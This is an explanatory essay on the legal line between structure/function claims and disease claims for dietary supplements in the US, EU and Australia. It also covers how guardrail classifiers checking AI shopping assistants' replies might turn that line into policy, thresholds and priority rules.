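# Turning Unclear Legal Lines into Classifier Rules for AI Outputs: The Case of Structure/Function and Disease Claims

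## Supplement claims and guardrail classifiers: the background

In the United States, a company that sells dietary supplements (vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products) may print "support immunity" on a bottle but not "boost the immune system against colds and flu", because colds and flu are diseases. The example and the reason come from *Dietary Supplements* (2012), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services. In the audit's other example, a product may claim that it "curbs appetite to help with weight loss" but not that it will "aid weight loss to treat obesity", because obesity is also a disease.

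The law permits structure/function claims for supplements, which are statements that a product affects or maintains a normal structure or function of the body. It forbids disease claims, which state or imply that a product diagnoses, mitigates, treats, cures or prevents a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which polices supplement labels, has issued regulations and guidance on the difference and acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart. The same difficulty now arises when AI systems write product descriptions or answer shoppers' questions. A common safeguard is a guardrail classifier, a model that checks whether an AI system's input or output breaks a stated policy.

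### Intended use and the definition of a drug

American law defines a drug largely by what its seller intends it to do. Under section 201(g)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Definitions; generally*, a product is a drug if its seller means it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (clause B). A product other than food is also a drug if its seller means it to affect the body's structure or functions (clause C).

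The same capsule can be a supplement or a drug depending on the claims on its label, since FDA can use those claims as evidence of intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Dietary Supplement Labeling Claims* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, a drug generally needs FDA's approval before anyone may sell it, while FDA does not approve supplement labels in advance. Drug approval requires substantial evidence from laboratory studies and clinical trials.

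Clause C used to be a problem for supplements. It excludes food, so a dairy can advertise milk as good for the bones without making the milk a drug under that clause. Supplements do not share that exemption, because the Act treats them as food for most purposes but not for the definition of a drug. Under clause C alone, a calcium tablet labeled "builds strong bones" would be a drug.

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) changed that result. Congress added a sentence to the definition, under which a supplement does not become a drug "under clause (C)" merely because its label carries a truthful statement that complies with a new provision, section 403(r)(6). Congress left clause (B), the disease clause, unchanged, so a supplement labeled as a treatment for a disease is still a drug, even if the claim is true. For example, a seller with good evidence that an herb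 eases arthritis pain still makes the herb a drug by printing that on the bottle.

### Section 403(r)(6) and its three duties

Section 403(r)(6) (full text on govinfo) permits four kinds of statement on a supplement label. A label may describe the role of a nutrient or ingredient in affecting the body's structure or function; FDA's public explainer, *Structure/Function Claims*, gives the example "calcium builds strong bones". It may describe the documented mechanism by which an ingredient maintains such a structure or function, as in "antioxidants maintain cell integrity". It may describe general well-being. Finally, it may claim a benefit against a classical nutrient deficiency disease such as scurvy, if it also states how common the disease is in the United States. Because this last kind of claim can name a disease, a filter that searched only for disease names would block some lawful labels.

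None of these statements may present the product as a way to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a particular disease or "class of diseases". In January 2000, FDA issued a regulation to clarify this restriction. It defines disease and lists ten criteria for recognizing disease claims, including implied ones. FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) restates the regulation in plain language for small firms.

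A seller who stays on the right side of the bar still has three duties.

The first is substantiation, which means that the manufacturer must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading before making it. In its guidance, FDA recommends "competent and reliable scientific evidence", preferably from human studies, that supports each meaning a reader might take from the claim. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives the example of a product that claims to "promote weight loss" based on a study in which its main ingredient temporarily raised metabolism. The study did not show that anyone lost weight, so it does not support the claim. But the guidance is not binding, the evidence stays in the manufacturer's files, and FDA cannot make a firm hand it over. In court, the agency has to prove that the claim is false or misleading.

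The manufacturer's second duty is to notify FDA of the claim no later than 30 days after first marketing the product with it, so the product may already be on the shelves when the agency learns of the wording. According to FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* (2005), the notice includes the firm's name and address, the text of the statement, the ingredient or supplement it concerns and the product's name, and is signed by someone who can certify that the firm has substantiation for the claim. FDA does not grant permission for claims, but it checks the notices and writes to firms whose wording it considers outside the definition.

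The third duty is to include a disclaimer in boldface with fixed wording: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." A label with several claims may use the plural ("These statements have not ..."), but FDA allows no other change. Including the disclaimer does not make a disease claim lawful, because section 403(r)(6) sets the disclaimer and the bar on disease claims as separate conditions, and a statement must meet both. For example, a claim on a bottle that the product prevents flu is illegal however prominent the disclaimer is.

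Compliance with these duties is patchy. The inspector general's staff examined 127 weight-loss and immune-support products and found that 7 percent had no disclaimer. The staff picked the products deliberately from two fast-growing segments, so the figure does not describe supplements in general.

The only part of this scheme now visibly changing is where the disclaimer must appear on the package. FDA's regulation requires it on every panel that bears a claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), dated December 11, the agency admitted that it had rarely if ever enforced this requirement, said it would not do so for now, and called an amendment likely. Labels must still carry the disclaimer and link it to each claim, for instance with an asterisk. In May, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, an industry group, asked FDA for a rule that a single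 boxed disclaimer on one panel is enough (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026). Sherman's *Mid-year 2026* (2026), a trade-press review of the first half of the year, found growing pressure on supplement companies from several directions but no single event that had fundamentally changed the regulation.

### Health claims, and the three kinds side by side

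A third kind of claim, the health claim, falls between these two. It links a food substance to a disease or health-related condition, as in "calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis". Until 1984, FDA treated such statements as drug claims. That year, the Kellogg Company marketed a high-fiber cereal as a way to lower the risk of some cancers, with the endorsement of the National Cancer Institute, and FDA allowed this. Congress responded with the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which lets FDA authorize a health claim by regulation if qualified experts are in "significant scientific agreement" that the evidence supports it. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA had authorized twelve by August 2025.

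FDA also tolerates some health claims with weaker evidence. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court held that FDA had violated the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech, by refusing four health claims outright when a disclaimer might have kept them from being misleading. FDA has since allowed "qualified" health claims. It sends the applicant a letter promising not to enforce the stricter standard as long as the claim appears with approved wording about the strength of the evidence. For example, a yogurt maker may link eating yogurt regularly to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes if the label adds that FDA has found only limited supporting information.

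Health claims and disease claims can look alike because both mention a disease. Under FDA's reading, a claim that a product reduces the risk of getting a disease can be a health claim, but a claim that it cures, mitigates or treats an existing disease makes the product a drug. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), sellers of saw palmetto extract wanted to claim that it eased the urinary symptoms of an enlarged prostate. They argued that this was a health claim because it linked a substance to a disease. The court found that the two statutory definitions partly overlap and deferred to FDA's reading as reasonable. The Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in 2024, so a court considering the question anew would have to decide for itself which reading is best.

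The same calcium tablet can carry a claim of any of the three kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | Who must approve it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure/function claim | "Calcium builds strong bones" | Nobody. The manufacturer needs evidence, must notify FDA within 30 days of first marketing and must print the disclaimer | A false or misleading claim makes the product "misbranded", and nobody may ship it in interstate commerce |
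| Health claim | "Calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis" | FDA, by regulation; for a qualified claim, FDA by letter | Without authorization the product is misbranded, and FDA may treat it as an unapproved drug |
| Disease claim | "Calcium treats osteoporosis" | FDA, by approving the product as a drug | FDA treats the product as an unapproved drug: a warning letter, seizure, an injunction or criminal prosecution may follow |

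The requirements in the first row are far easier to meet than those in the other two, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a manufacturer may choose its wording for that reason. For example, a label might say that a cereal "helps with digestion" instead of saying that it reduces the risk of diverticulitis. Anyone who builds a filter for such texts should therefore expect many that sit close to the legal line.

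### How a guardrail classifier works

A guardrail classifier usually checks an AI system's reply before the user sees it. Some classifiers also check what the user typed. The process has four steps.

1. **Text and context go in.** The text is the draft reply. The context may include the user's question, earlier messages, the page on which the assistant runs and the product under discussion. How much of this the classifier receives is a design choice, and it matters a good deal. "It supports immunity" is harmless in reply to a question about what zinc does. In reply to a shopper who asks whether the tablets will keep her from catching flu, it comes close to a yes.

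2. **The classifier applies a written policy.** This is the specification: the policy itself together with its examples, exceptions and defaults. In some systems a language model reads the specification afresh each time, alongside the text. In others, people first sort thousands of sample texts according to the specification and engineers train a smaller model on the results, so that the policy reaches the classifier only through those samples.

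3. **A score comes out, and the system compares it with a threshold.** The score is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the text violates the policy. The threshold is the score above which the classifier blocks. Suppose that "supports immunity" scores 0.05, "boosts the immune system against colds and flu" scores 0.97, and "helps you stay well all winter" scores 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 stops the last two. At 0.8 only the colds-and-flu sentence is stopped.

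4. **The system returns a verdict.** The simplest systems only allow or block. Others use two thresholds and treat the scores in between differently, by having the assistant rewrite the reply or by referring it to a person.

Such a system over-blocks when it stops a statement that the law, correctly read, permits, and under-blocks when it passes one that the law forbids. Raising the threshold reduces over-blocking but increases under-blocking. Both errors are judged against the law, not the specification, so a classifier can follow its specification perfectly and still make them. If the specification wrongly lists "supports immunity" as a disease claim, the classifier will give that statement a high score and block it every time. Fixing this requires correcting the specification, because no sensible threshold would let the statement through.

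A text classifier also can't check every part of the law, because some requirements depend on facts outside the text. If two firms print the same sentence about bones and only one has studies to support it, only that firm acts lawfully. The text also doesn't show whether a firm has sent the required notice to FDA. A classifier can look for a missing disclaimer, compare a health claim with the list of authorized ones, and judge whether a sentence makes a disease claim. The last of these is the hard one. Whether the law applies to the sentence at all depends on who is speaking and on whose behalf.

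A company that deploys an assistant cannot have a lawyer review every reply, and a program cannot apply a prohibition as written if it depends on intended use and implication. The company has to decide beforehand which wordings pass, which fail, and how to handle the doubtful ones. Otherwise, the decision is left to the model and will vary from one reply to the next.

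## Why the line is unclear, and three ways of drawing it

A company that wants to settle doubtful claims in advance needs to know why each claim is doubtful, because what resolves one kind of doubt may not resolve another. Supplement claims can be doubtful because of vagueness, ambiguity, overlap or dependence on context, though in everyday speech people call all four "vague".

### Four sources of unclarity

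A vague term has no sharp cut-off. In *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), which set out the January regulation and answered public comments on it, FDA declined to treat mild memory problems associated with aging as a disease but kept senile dementia in the disease category. Memory declines gradually, and no particular day separates ordinary forgetfulness from dementia. A label that offers help with forgotten names probably does not make a disease claim, one aimed at people who no longer recognize their children does, and "for when your memory starts to worry you" lies somewhere in between. More facts about the product would not settle that last case. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and a slightly different one would be just as defensible.

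An ambiguous claim has two readings, each of which may be clear. "Supports healthy blood sugar levels" can mean that the product helps keep normal levels normal, which is a structure/function claim. It can also mean that the product brings high levels down to healthy ones, which amounts to a claim to treat diabetes. The usual fix is to reword the claim. Adding "for people whose blood sugar is already normal" removes the second reading. An assistant can reword its own draft, so this is often the easiest of the four problems for a filter to handle.

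A statement can also have one definite meaning and still fit both categories. "Shrinks an enlarged prostate" describes both an effect on the structure of the body and the treatment of a disease. Rewording doesn't remove this overlap unless it changes what the seller is claiming. Classifying such statements requires a priority rule, which determines which category applies when both fit.

FDA's treatment of citations depends on context. When a product's labeling cites a scientific article whose title names a disease, FDA accepts the citation if it appears in an ordinary list of references supporting a structure/function claim. Bold type, large type or a prominent position may make the citation suggest that the product acts on the disease. FDA counts the citation as a disease claim if it appears on the bottle or its packaging. The title is the same in all these cases, so a classifier that receives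 only the words cannot tell them apart.

The classic account of hard cases comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1958 essay "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals". Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unsettled whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, a judge cannot deduce the answer from the word and has to consider the rule's purpose when deciding. Debatable cases do not make the core uncertain, so "cures arthritis" is still clearly a disease claim even though the status of "supports joint comfort" is debatable.

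Hart's picture fits vagueness best. It fits overlap badly, since "shrinks an enlarged prostate" lies in the core of both categories and a sharper definition of either would leave it there. It also handles context badly, as Lon Fuller of Harvard pointed out in a reply the same year. Fuller imagined local patriots mounting a military truck, in working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Similarly, a filter that has learned to treat disease names as the core of the prohibition will err when one appears in a bibliography.

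### The argument that no principled line exists

Some of the people who commented on FDA's proposal held that the line is worse than blurred, and that it may be impossible to draw one in a principled way. FDA supplied the main premises itself, in its answer to another comment. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A disease is, or at least causes, an abnormality in the structure or function of the body.
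2. A product that treats or prevents a disease therefore works, as a rule, by changing or preserving some structure or function.
3. A seller can describe that effect without naming the disease.
4. Taken literally, the description is a structure/function claim.
5. So nearly every disease claim has a twin that reports the same effect on the body and looks like a permitted claim.
6. A distinction that forbids one twin and permits the other depends only on the choice of words, and so it is not principled.

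Statins, the common cholesterol drugs, are an example. "Reduces the liver's production of cholesterol" names no disease and describes an organ's function, but it also describes how statins treat patients. The fifth step needs the word "nearly" because products such as antibiotics act on germs rather than on the body. The argument also works in reverse. Strong bones are, among other things, bones without osteoporosis, so even "calcium builds strong bones" corresponds to a forbidden disease claim.

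FDA granted most of this. It accepted that a seller could describe almost any treatment by its effects on structure or function, and agreed that clear lines may be very difficult to draw. But it said Congress had left it no choice. FDA concluded from the bar on disease claims in section 403(r)(6) and the wording of the mandatory disclaimer that a statement belonging to both categories is a disease claim. It would therefore identify the disease claims first, and only the remaining statements could qualify as structure/function claims.

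Commenters proposed two alternatives to drawing a line between structure/function claims and disease claims. One was to allow any claim that is truthful and not misleading. FDA replied that the law already requires this of every claim, and that this test doesn't distinguish the two kinds. The other was to let labels educate buyers about the diseases a claim might bring to mind, including their symptoms and when to see a doctor. FDA thought this would make buyers more likely to believe the product treats those diseases.

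FDA's position is hard to fault as a reading of the statute, but it doesn't fully answer the argument. The priority rule settles cases of overlap, because a disease claim is still treated as one even if it is also a structure/function claim. But the rule doesn't help identify disease claims, which the fifth step makes difficult. If every statement that could be reworded as a disease claim counted as one, "calcium builds strong bones" would not be allowed, and Congress would have permitted almost nothing. If only statements that name a disease counted, any seller could avoid the rule by paraphrasing. The law requires a line somewhere between these extremes, but that requirement gives no reason to prefer one place over another.

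A better answer comes from another part of the same notice, where FDA explained why unreviewed disease claims are dangerous. Buyers may treat a serious illness themselves without a diagnosis, replace a proven treatment with an unproven one, or skip a cancer screening because they feel protected. On this account, the twins differ in what a buyer is likely to do after reading them. Someone with diabetes might well give up a prescription after reading "lowers high blood sugar", but is much less likely to do so after reading "Chromium plays a role in how the body uses sugar", even if both sentences report the same mechanism. The sixth step of the argument overlooks that wording can be a principled basis for a distinction when the wording leads to the harm.

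This answer depends on likelihood, which comes in degrees. FDA can use the principle to rank two claims by how dangerous they are, but the principle does not set the point at which a claim becomes too dangerous, so FDA still had to choose one. Other commenters feared that buyers would wrongly assume that the government had reviewed everything on a label. If buyers do assume this, permitted claims also mislead people, and they differ less from their prohibited counterparts than FDA's reasoning requires.

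### Rules and standards

Such a point can be chosen in advance or as cases arise. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its economic analysis of law on this difference in timing. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, as they do with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a judge decides afterwards what the law prohibited, for example whether 50 miles an hour in heavy rain was excessive.

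Rules typically cost more to make, and standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who judge them later. FDA's regulation shows how much work making a rule can take. The April 1998 proposal drew more than 235,000 submissions. Many were form letters, but over 22,000 were individual ones, and FDA held a public meeting and reopened the comment period before it finished in January 2000. That expense has to be weighed against the number of firms that would otherwise have had to interpret the statute themselves. FDA estimated that about 22,500 supplement labels carried structure/function claims, and without a regulation, a firm would have had to pay someone to guess how the agency or a court would read each one.

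Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each case, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* larger than *S* and *s* larger than *r*. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if *R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, or *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). As an invented example, a detailed policy on immunity claims might cost $40,000 to write and one cent per reply to apply, while a one-line instruction might cost $1,000 to write but need $50 of a lawyer's time per reply. The detailed policy pays for itself after about 780 replies, which a busy shopping assistant might produce in an hour. This calculation leaves out the cost of wrong verdicts. It also assumes that the cases resemble one another. A provision about a rare herb that comes up twice a year may never earn back the cost of writing it.

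Timing also affects whether firms follow the law. A firm is more likely to comply if it can find out cheaply what the law requires before it acts. If the law's content is settled only afterward, the firm may guess wrong or not try to guess. This is a strong argument for settling the content early for supplements, because a firm has to choose its wording before it prints the label.

Kaplow distinguished how early the law gets its content from how detailed that content is. People often object that rules are crude, since a speed limit takes no account of the weather, but that objection concerns detail. A legislature can write separate limits for rain, trucks and school hours, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at a single fact. A crude rule will forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. More detail can reduce both errors, but it takes more work.

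American supplement law mixes rules and standards. The bar on disease claims in section 403(r)(6) is a standard. FDA's regulation spells out part of what it means in advance, but the agency declined to list forbidden words. Developers who govern AI models with written principles face the same trade-off. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) consider vague principles riskier in AI than in law because no court or agency is there to correct a bad reading.

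### The closed list in the European Union

A legislature can also list the permitted claims instead of describing them. The European Union does this in Regulation 1924/2006, which reverses the American default for structure/function claims. Any advertising or labeling claim that "states, suggests or implies" a relationship between a food and health is unlawful unless it appears on a list of authorized claims. The Regulation calls all such statements, including "calcium builds strong bones," health claims, a term American law uses far more narrowly. General praise of a food's health benefits is lawful only next to a specific claim from the list. When the system came fully into force in December 2012, Britain's advertising regulator warned that even "superfood" would probably count as general praise, according to NutraIngredients' *It’s official! There are 222 general function approved health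 claims* (2012).

The list took years to compile. *Health Claims on Botanical Substances Prohibited Pending Commission Evaluation* (Parziale, 2025) reports that member states had sent in about 44,000 proposals by January 2008, and that removing duplicates left about 4,600. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, then checked whether the substance was defined well enough to study, whether the claimed effect was good for health, and whether the studies established cause and effect, according to a 2012 European Commission memo. The Commission, the EU's executive, makes the final decision. By December 2012 it had approved 222 claims about general functions of the body and rejected more than 1,500. A rejected claim is not necessarily false, since a claim about a poorly defined extract could fail the first check.

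Sellers gained something close to a lookup table. A typical entry in the European Commission's *EU Register on nutrition and health claims* (2013) gives the wording, "Barley grain fibre contributes to an increase in faecal bulk", and the condition that the food must be high in that fiber. Any food business may use an authorized claim if it meets the conditions, and nobody has to work out what the seller intended.

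Even this approach requires some interpretation, because the EU applies the same conditions to other wording that has the same meaning for consumers. The authorized claim for calcium is that it "is needed for the maintenance of normal bones". "Helps keep your bones normal" is presumably equivalent, but "Builds strong bones" may not be, because it could suggest a gain in strength, and the authorized claim covers only maintenance.

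### Plants on hold

The largest gap in the list concerns plants. In September 2010 the Commission stopped assessing claims for "botanicals" (plant and herbal substances), mainly because hardly anyone had tested these substances in controlled human studies. Food Compliance International's *The CJEU clarifies use of health claims on botanicals* (2025) puts the backlog at over 2,000 applications. Since 2012 the Commission has kept these claims on a separate "on-hold" list, neither authorized nor rejected, so in practice the register has a third status that the Regulation did not provide for permanently.

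The delay stems from a dispute about evidence. EFSA regards placebo-controlled randomized trials as the highest standard. Critics reply that foods often have mild effects on several parts of the body, which a trial of one ingredient and one outcome can miss, and that small firms cannot afford such trials. Parziale also points out that the maker of a traditional herbal medicine may rely on a long history of use, while the seller of a food supplement containing the same plant may not, which is inconsistent.

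The Commission has considered two ways to resolve the on-hold claims. It could apply the Regulation in full, but PGEU's *Botanicals and Health claims*, a statement by the European pharmacists' group, points out that most of the claims would then fail. Or it could accept traditional use as evidence. HBW Insight's *European Commission Suggests ‘Traditional Use’ Could Resolve Botanicals Deadlock* reports that the Commission's evaluation found this option worth exploring. Industry associations mostly favor it. The pharmacists oppose it, and so do consumer groups, who say that claims not backed by trials may mislead people.

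While the Commission hesitated, some German courts held that a ban on unlisted claims cannot bind a firm that has no way of getting its claim onto the list. The predominant view was that the ban applies, but that a seller may support general praise of a plant with a specific on-hold claim. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV* (2025). Novel Nutriology, a German company, had advertised a supplement with "mood-enhancing saffron extract". It cited an unblinded study in which 77 percent of 50 participants felt happier and better balanced after two weeks. It also claimed that a melon extract reduced stress and fatigue. A trade association sued to stop the advertising.

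The Court ruled on April 30, 2025, that the ban applies to plants like everything else until the Commission finishes its work, unless a transitional provision covers the claim. For claims about mood and behavior that no member state had authorized, the provision requires an application from before January 19, 2008. The saffron application was dated January 13, 2009, and there was none for the melon extract. The German Federal Court of Justice, which had referred the question, had noted the argument that the Commission's years of inaction might disproportionately restrict firms' freedom to conduct a business. The EU Court answered that firms could still sell such products without these claims, and that protecting health takes priority over economic interests. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an opinion before the judges decide, had reached the same result but criticized the Commission's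 inaction and raised the possibility of legal action over it.

The judgment removed much uncertainty for lawyers, but little for anyone who judges claims by their text alone. Identically worded claims about two herbs can differ in legality because of a filing date in 2008. Claims about bodily functions fall under a different transitional provision, which refers to national law. To apply these rules to the on-hold claims, a classifier would need the application records and each country's law as well as the text.

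Nothing published in 2026 appears to have lifted the hold. Administrative delays were still slowing legislation on botanical ingredients at the start of the year, according to NutraIngredients' *European supplement regulations to watch in 2026* (2026). In June, Nathanail's *Revision of the EFSA Botanicals Guidance* (2026) presented EFSA's ongoing project to merge three of its documents on botanicals into one, but those documents cover safety, not claims. For other substances, the list changes slowly. NutraIngredients' *Mid year regulatory round up updates from Europe* (2026) reported one ingredient with a favorable EFSA opinion on a health claim by mid-July. On May 26, the Commission adopted a regulation to refuse a single claim, according to EFTA's *Factsheet* (2026).

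The list has not removed the line between supplements and medicines either. On December 1, Haslam (2026) reported in *Belgium outlines health claim rules that could classify supplements as medicines* on new guidance from the Belgian medicines agency. The guidance identifies wording and pictures that could cause a supplement to be classified as a medicine, in areas such as digestion, immunity and sleep. It is not binding, and classification still depends on each product's overall presentation. Twenty years after the Regulation, sellers in one of the world's most list-based systems still face a standard at the boundary with medicines.

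### Australia's permitted indications

Australia built its list differently. It regulates most supplements as low-risk "listed medicines" under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989. Firms used to write a product's "indications", the uses for which they offer it, in their own words when they applied. Since March 2018, they have had to choose from a list of more than a thousand permitted indications kept by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's medicines regulator. Firms had three years from that date to bring existing products into line.

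The TGA decides in advance which uses are mild enough for this route, but it does not check the evidence for each product before sale. Instead, the firm certifies that it holds the evidence, much as an American manufacturer does. For many indications, the evidence may be a tradition of use, provided that the label says so clearly. This is largely why herbal products did not delay the Australian list as they did the European one. The Australian list therefore provides less certainty, because it establishes that a firm may make a kind of claim but not that the claim is true of a particular product. The list also excludes serious diseases. To go beyond the permitted indications, a firm must use a route on which the TGA assesses the evidence first.

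A company could limit what its AI system says about supplements to a closed list of vetted sentences. In the EU, a filter enforcing such a list would come fairly close to the law itself. In the United States, it would block many lawful statements, because American law permits claims that are not on any list. The assistant would also be of little use to a shopper with an unusual question. If the company lets the assistant paraphrase, the filter can no longer rely on lookup and has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Even a vetted sentence repeated verbatim can become a disease claim because of the shopper's question.

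## What counts as a disease

American law has no closed list of permitted claims, so a firm or a filter has to start with what "disease" means. Congress barred disease claims in 1994 without defining the word, and FDA defined it in its January 2000 regulation, at 21 CFR 101.93(g)(1).

### The definition, phrase by phrase

FDA's guide for small firms repeats the definition of a disease as "damage to an organ, part, structure, or system of the body such ...", as in cardiovascular disease. This covers damage to anything from an artery to the immune system. A scarred knee that still bends normally is not diseased under this definition.

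The definition also covers "a state of health leading to such dysfunctioning", with hypertension as the example. Someone with high blood pressure may feel well and have no organ damage yet, but the condition counts because it can lead to dysfunction. The definition doesn't specify how likely or imminent the dysfunction has to be.

Finally, the definition excludes "diseases resulting from essential nutrient deficiencies", such as scurvy (caused by a lack of vitamin C) and pellagra (caused by a lack of niacin), although doctors consider both to be diseases. The exclusion matches section 403(r)(6), which permits claims about classical deficiency diseases.

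In the notice that accompanied the regulation, FDA said it would accept indirect evidence of "damage", including an organ's failure to function properly. Without this interpretation, depression and migraine might not qualify as diseases, because doctors usually cannot identify a damaged part. On FDA's reading, damage and malfunction are nearly a single requirement. A classifier given only the text of the definition could easily get migraine wrong, because the interpretation appears only in the notice.

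### The broader definition that FDA withdrew

FDA wrote the definition in 1993 for health claims on food. It worried that people would read the word "damage" in that definition as covering only serious or long-term diseases, and not headaches, for example. In April 1998 FDA proposed a broader definition, based on standard medical and legal ones. A disease would have been any abnormality in the structure or function of a part of the body that showed itself in "a characteristic set of one or more signs or symptoms". Signs included laboratory measurements such as elevated cholesterol or blood sugar.

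The supplement industry objected strongly. The Council for Responsible Nutrition warned that the new definition could "consume" the whole category of structure/function claims, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA "disease" definition for supplements threatens structure/function claims* (1998). The Council particularly opposed including "structure or function" in the definition of disease. If every departure from normal function is a disease, a claim to improve a function will very often be a disease claim. Another commenter said that wrinkles and gray hair would qualify as diseases. FDA replied that many critics had overlooked the requirement for characteristic signs or symptoms. This was a weak defense, because one sign was enough and gray hair is a visible sign.

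Most health professional groups preferred the new definition. They pointed out that doctors cannot identify physical damage in most psychiatric illnesses or in the early stages of diabetes. Some commenters suggested compromises. One trade association wanted to count only "adverse" deviations and exclude signs characteristic of a natural state, and another commenter wanted to keep the 1993 text and add "impairment" after "damage". A third commenter wanted FDA to rely on common sense instead of a definition. FDA answered that it knew of no common-sense understanding of "disease", and the disagreement among the comments supports this.

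Most of the more than 235,000 submissions opposed all or part of the proposed rule. The choice between the two definitions was one of three main questions at the public meeting on August 4, 1999. In January 2000 FDA returned to the 1993 definition. It reasoned that Congress had wanted supplements to carry more claims without drug regulation, which favored a narrower definition, and that it could read the 1993 definition to cover every significant condition that medicine regards as a disease.

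These reasons conflict. If the old definition covers everything that medicine calls a disease, it can't be much narrower than the proposed one. Its text is even wider in one respect, because it has a clause about states of health that lead to dysfunction, which the proposed definition lacked. The practical difference probably concerns mild conditions. In *Deregulation and the Administrative Role*, Gilhooley (2001) connected the return to "damage" with another change in the final rule, which allowed claims about mild conditions that accompany normal stages of life.

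### Conditions that come with natural states

Under FDA's 1998 proposal, a claim about a condition that comes with aging, menopause, adolescence, the menstrual cycle or pregnancy was a disease claim if consumers or health professionals would recognize the condition as an abnormality. FDA gave hot flashes, premenstrual syndrome and presbyopia (the loss of close focus with age) as examples. The dispute was about these conditions, although many commenters thought FDA had proposed to call aging, pregnancy and the other natural states themselves diseases, which it never did.

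Commenters objected that these conditions are too common to be abnormal. Some proposed that anything affecting more than half the population should count as normal. Others proposed a test of whether the cause was "pathological", but FDA pointed out that dictionaries define that word by reference to disease, so the test would be circular. FDA accepted frequency as one criterion and added severity.

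Under the final regulation, an abnormal condition associated with a natural state or process is a disease if it "is uncommon or can cause significant or permanent harm". According to FDA's guide, a condition is uncommon if fewer than half of the people going through that stage or process have it. It can cause significant or permanent harm if preventing that harm requires effective treatment and such treatment is available.

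| Condition | Natural state | Do at least half have it? | Significant or permanent harm without treatment? | Disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot flashes | Menopause | Yes | No | No |
| Noncystic acne | Adolescence | Yes | No | No |
| Cystic acne | Adolescence | No | Yes, it can leave severe scars | Yes |
| Mild memory loss | Aging | Yes, as FDA sees it | No | No |
| Dementia | Aging | No | Yes | Yes |

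Dementia counts as a disease on frequency alone, since most older people never develop it. The guide's wording on harm fits dementia less well, because it requires an effective treatment and in 2002 no drug could stop Alzheimer's disease. Read literally, the guide would not count an untreatable condition as a disease if most old people had it, however terrible it was. FDA can't have meant that, but a program that applied the guide word for word would reach that result.

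Mild cognitive impairment is a hard case that falls between the two rows of the table. Doctors diagnose it in people whose memory or thinking is worse than normal for their age but who still manage daily life. Under the one-half test it is a disease, because most older people do not have it, even though its name sounds like the "mild memory problems" that FDA permits on labels.

The test's result can depend on which group is counted. FDA lists hair loss associated with aging as a permitted subject. Most men eventually lose hair, but the share is much smaller among women of fifty. FDA gave no prevalence figures for its examples, and did not say whether to count men and women separately or at what age "aging" begins. It also said it would "ordinarily" use the one-half figure, which leaves room for exceptions. Anyone turning the test into a classifier policy has to make these choices or, more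 sensibly, copy FDA's list of examples and use the test only for conditions not on it.

Before applying the test, one also has to decide whether a condition belongs to a natural state. Some commenters argued that benign prostate enlargement is so common among older men that it must be normal. FDA answered that the condition, like prostate cancer, becomes more common with age but is not a consequence of aging. It added that the condition would be a disease even if it were a consequence of aging, because it can cause lasting harm if untreated. FDA did not explain how to distinguish a consequence of aging from a condition that is merely more common in older people.

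### Morning sickness and the pregnancy reversal

FDA's January 2000 notice included pregnancy among the natural states. It listed ordinary morning sickness and leg edema (swelling of the legs) as conditions that supplement labels could mention, but kept hyperemesis gravidarum (severe, persistent vomiting), toxemia and acute psychosis of pregnancy as diseases. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Pregnancy-Related Structure/Function Claims Could Disrupt FDA's New Structure/Function Regulation* attributed the result to the one-half test. Ordinary morning sickness fits that test because most pregnant women have some nausea and the condition does no permanent harm if untreated.

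Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen and Godfrey Oakley, a former head of the birth defects division at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, asked FDA to classify nausea and leg swelling in pregnancy as diseases. Public Citizen's *Letter Regarding Regulations on Dietary Supplements* (2000) argues that pregnancy differs from aging or menopause because it is avoidable, but it is hard to see why that should make nausea a disease. The letter also argues that leg swelling can be an early symptom of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. This argument is stronger and fits FDA's own test, since a woman who treats the swelling herself may miss a condition that needs a doctor.

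Their main concern was the fetus. A substance that is harmless to a pregnant woman may damage her fetus, as the morning sickness drug thalidomide did. FDA had won worldwide praise almost forty years earlier for keeping thalidomide off the American market. Unlike supplement makers, makers of new drugs have to study effects on reproduction before approval. Wolfe and Oakley noted that 81 drugs were in FDA's highest category of pregnancy risk, including vitamin A, ephedrine and caffeine, which are also found in supplements.

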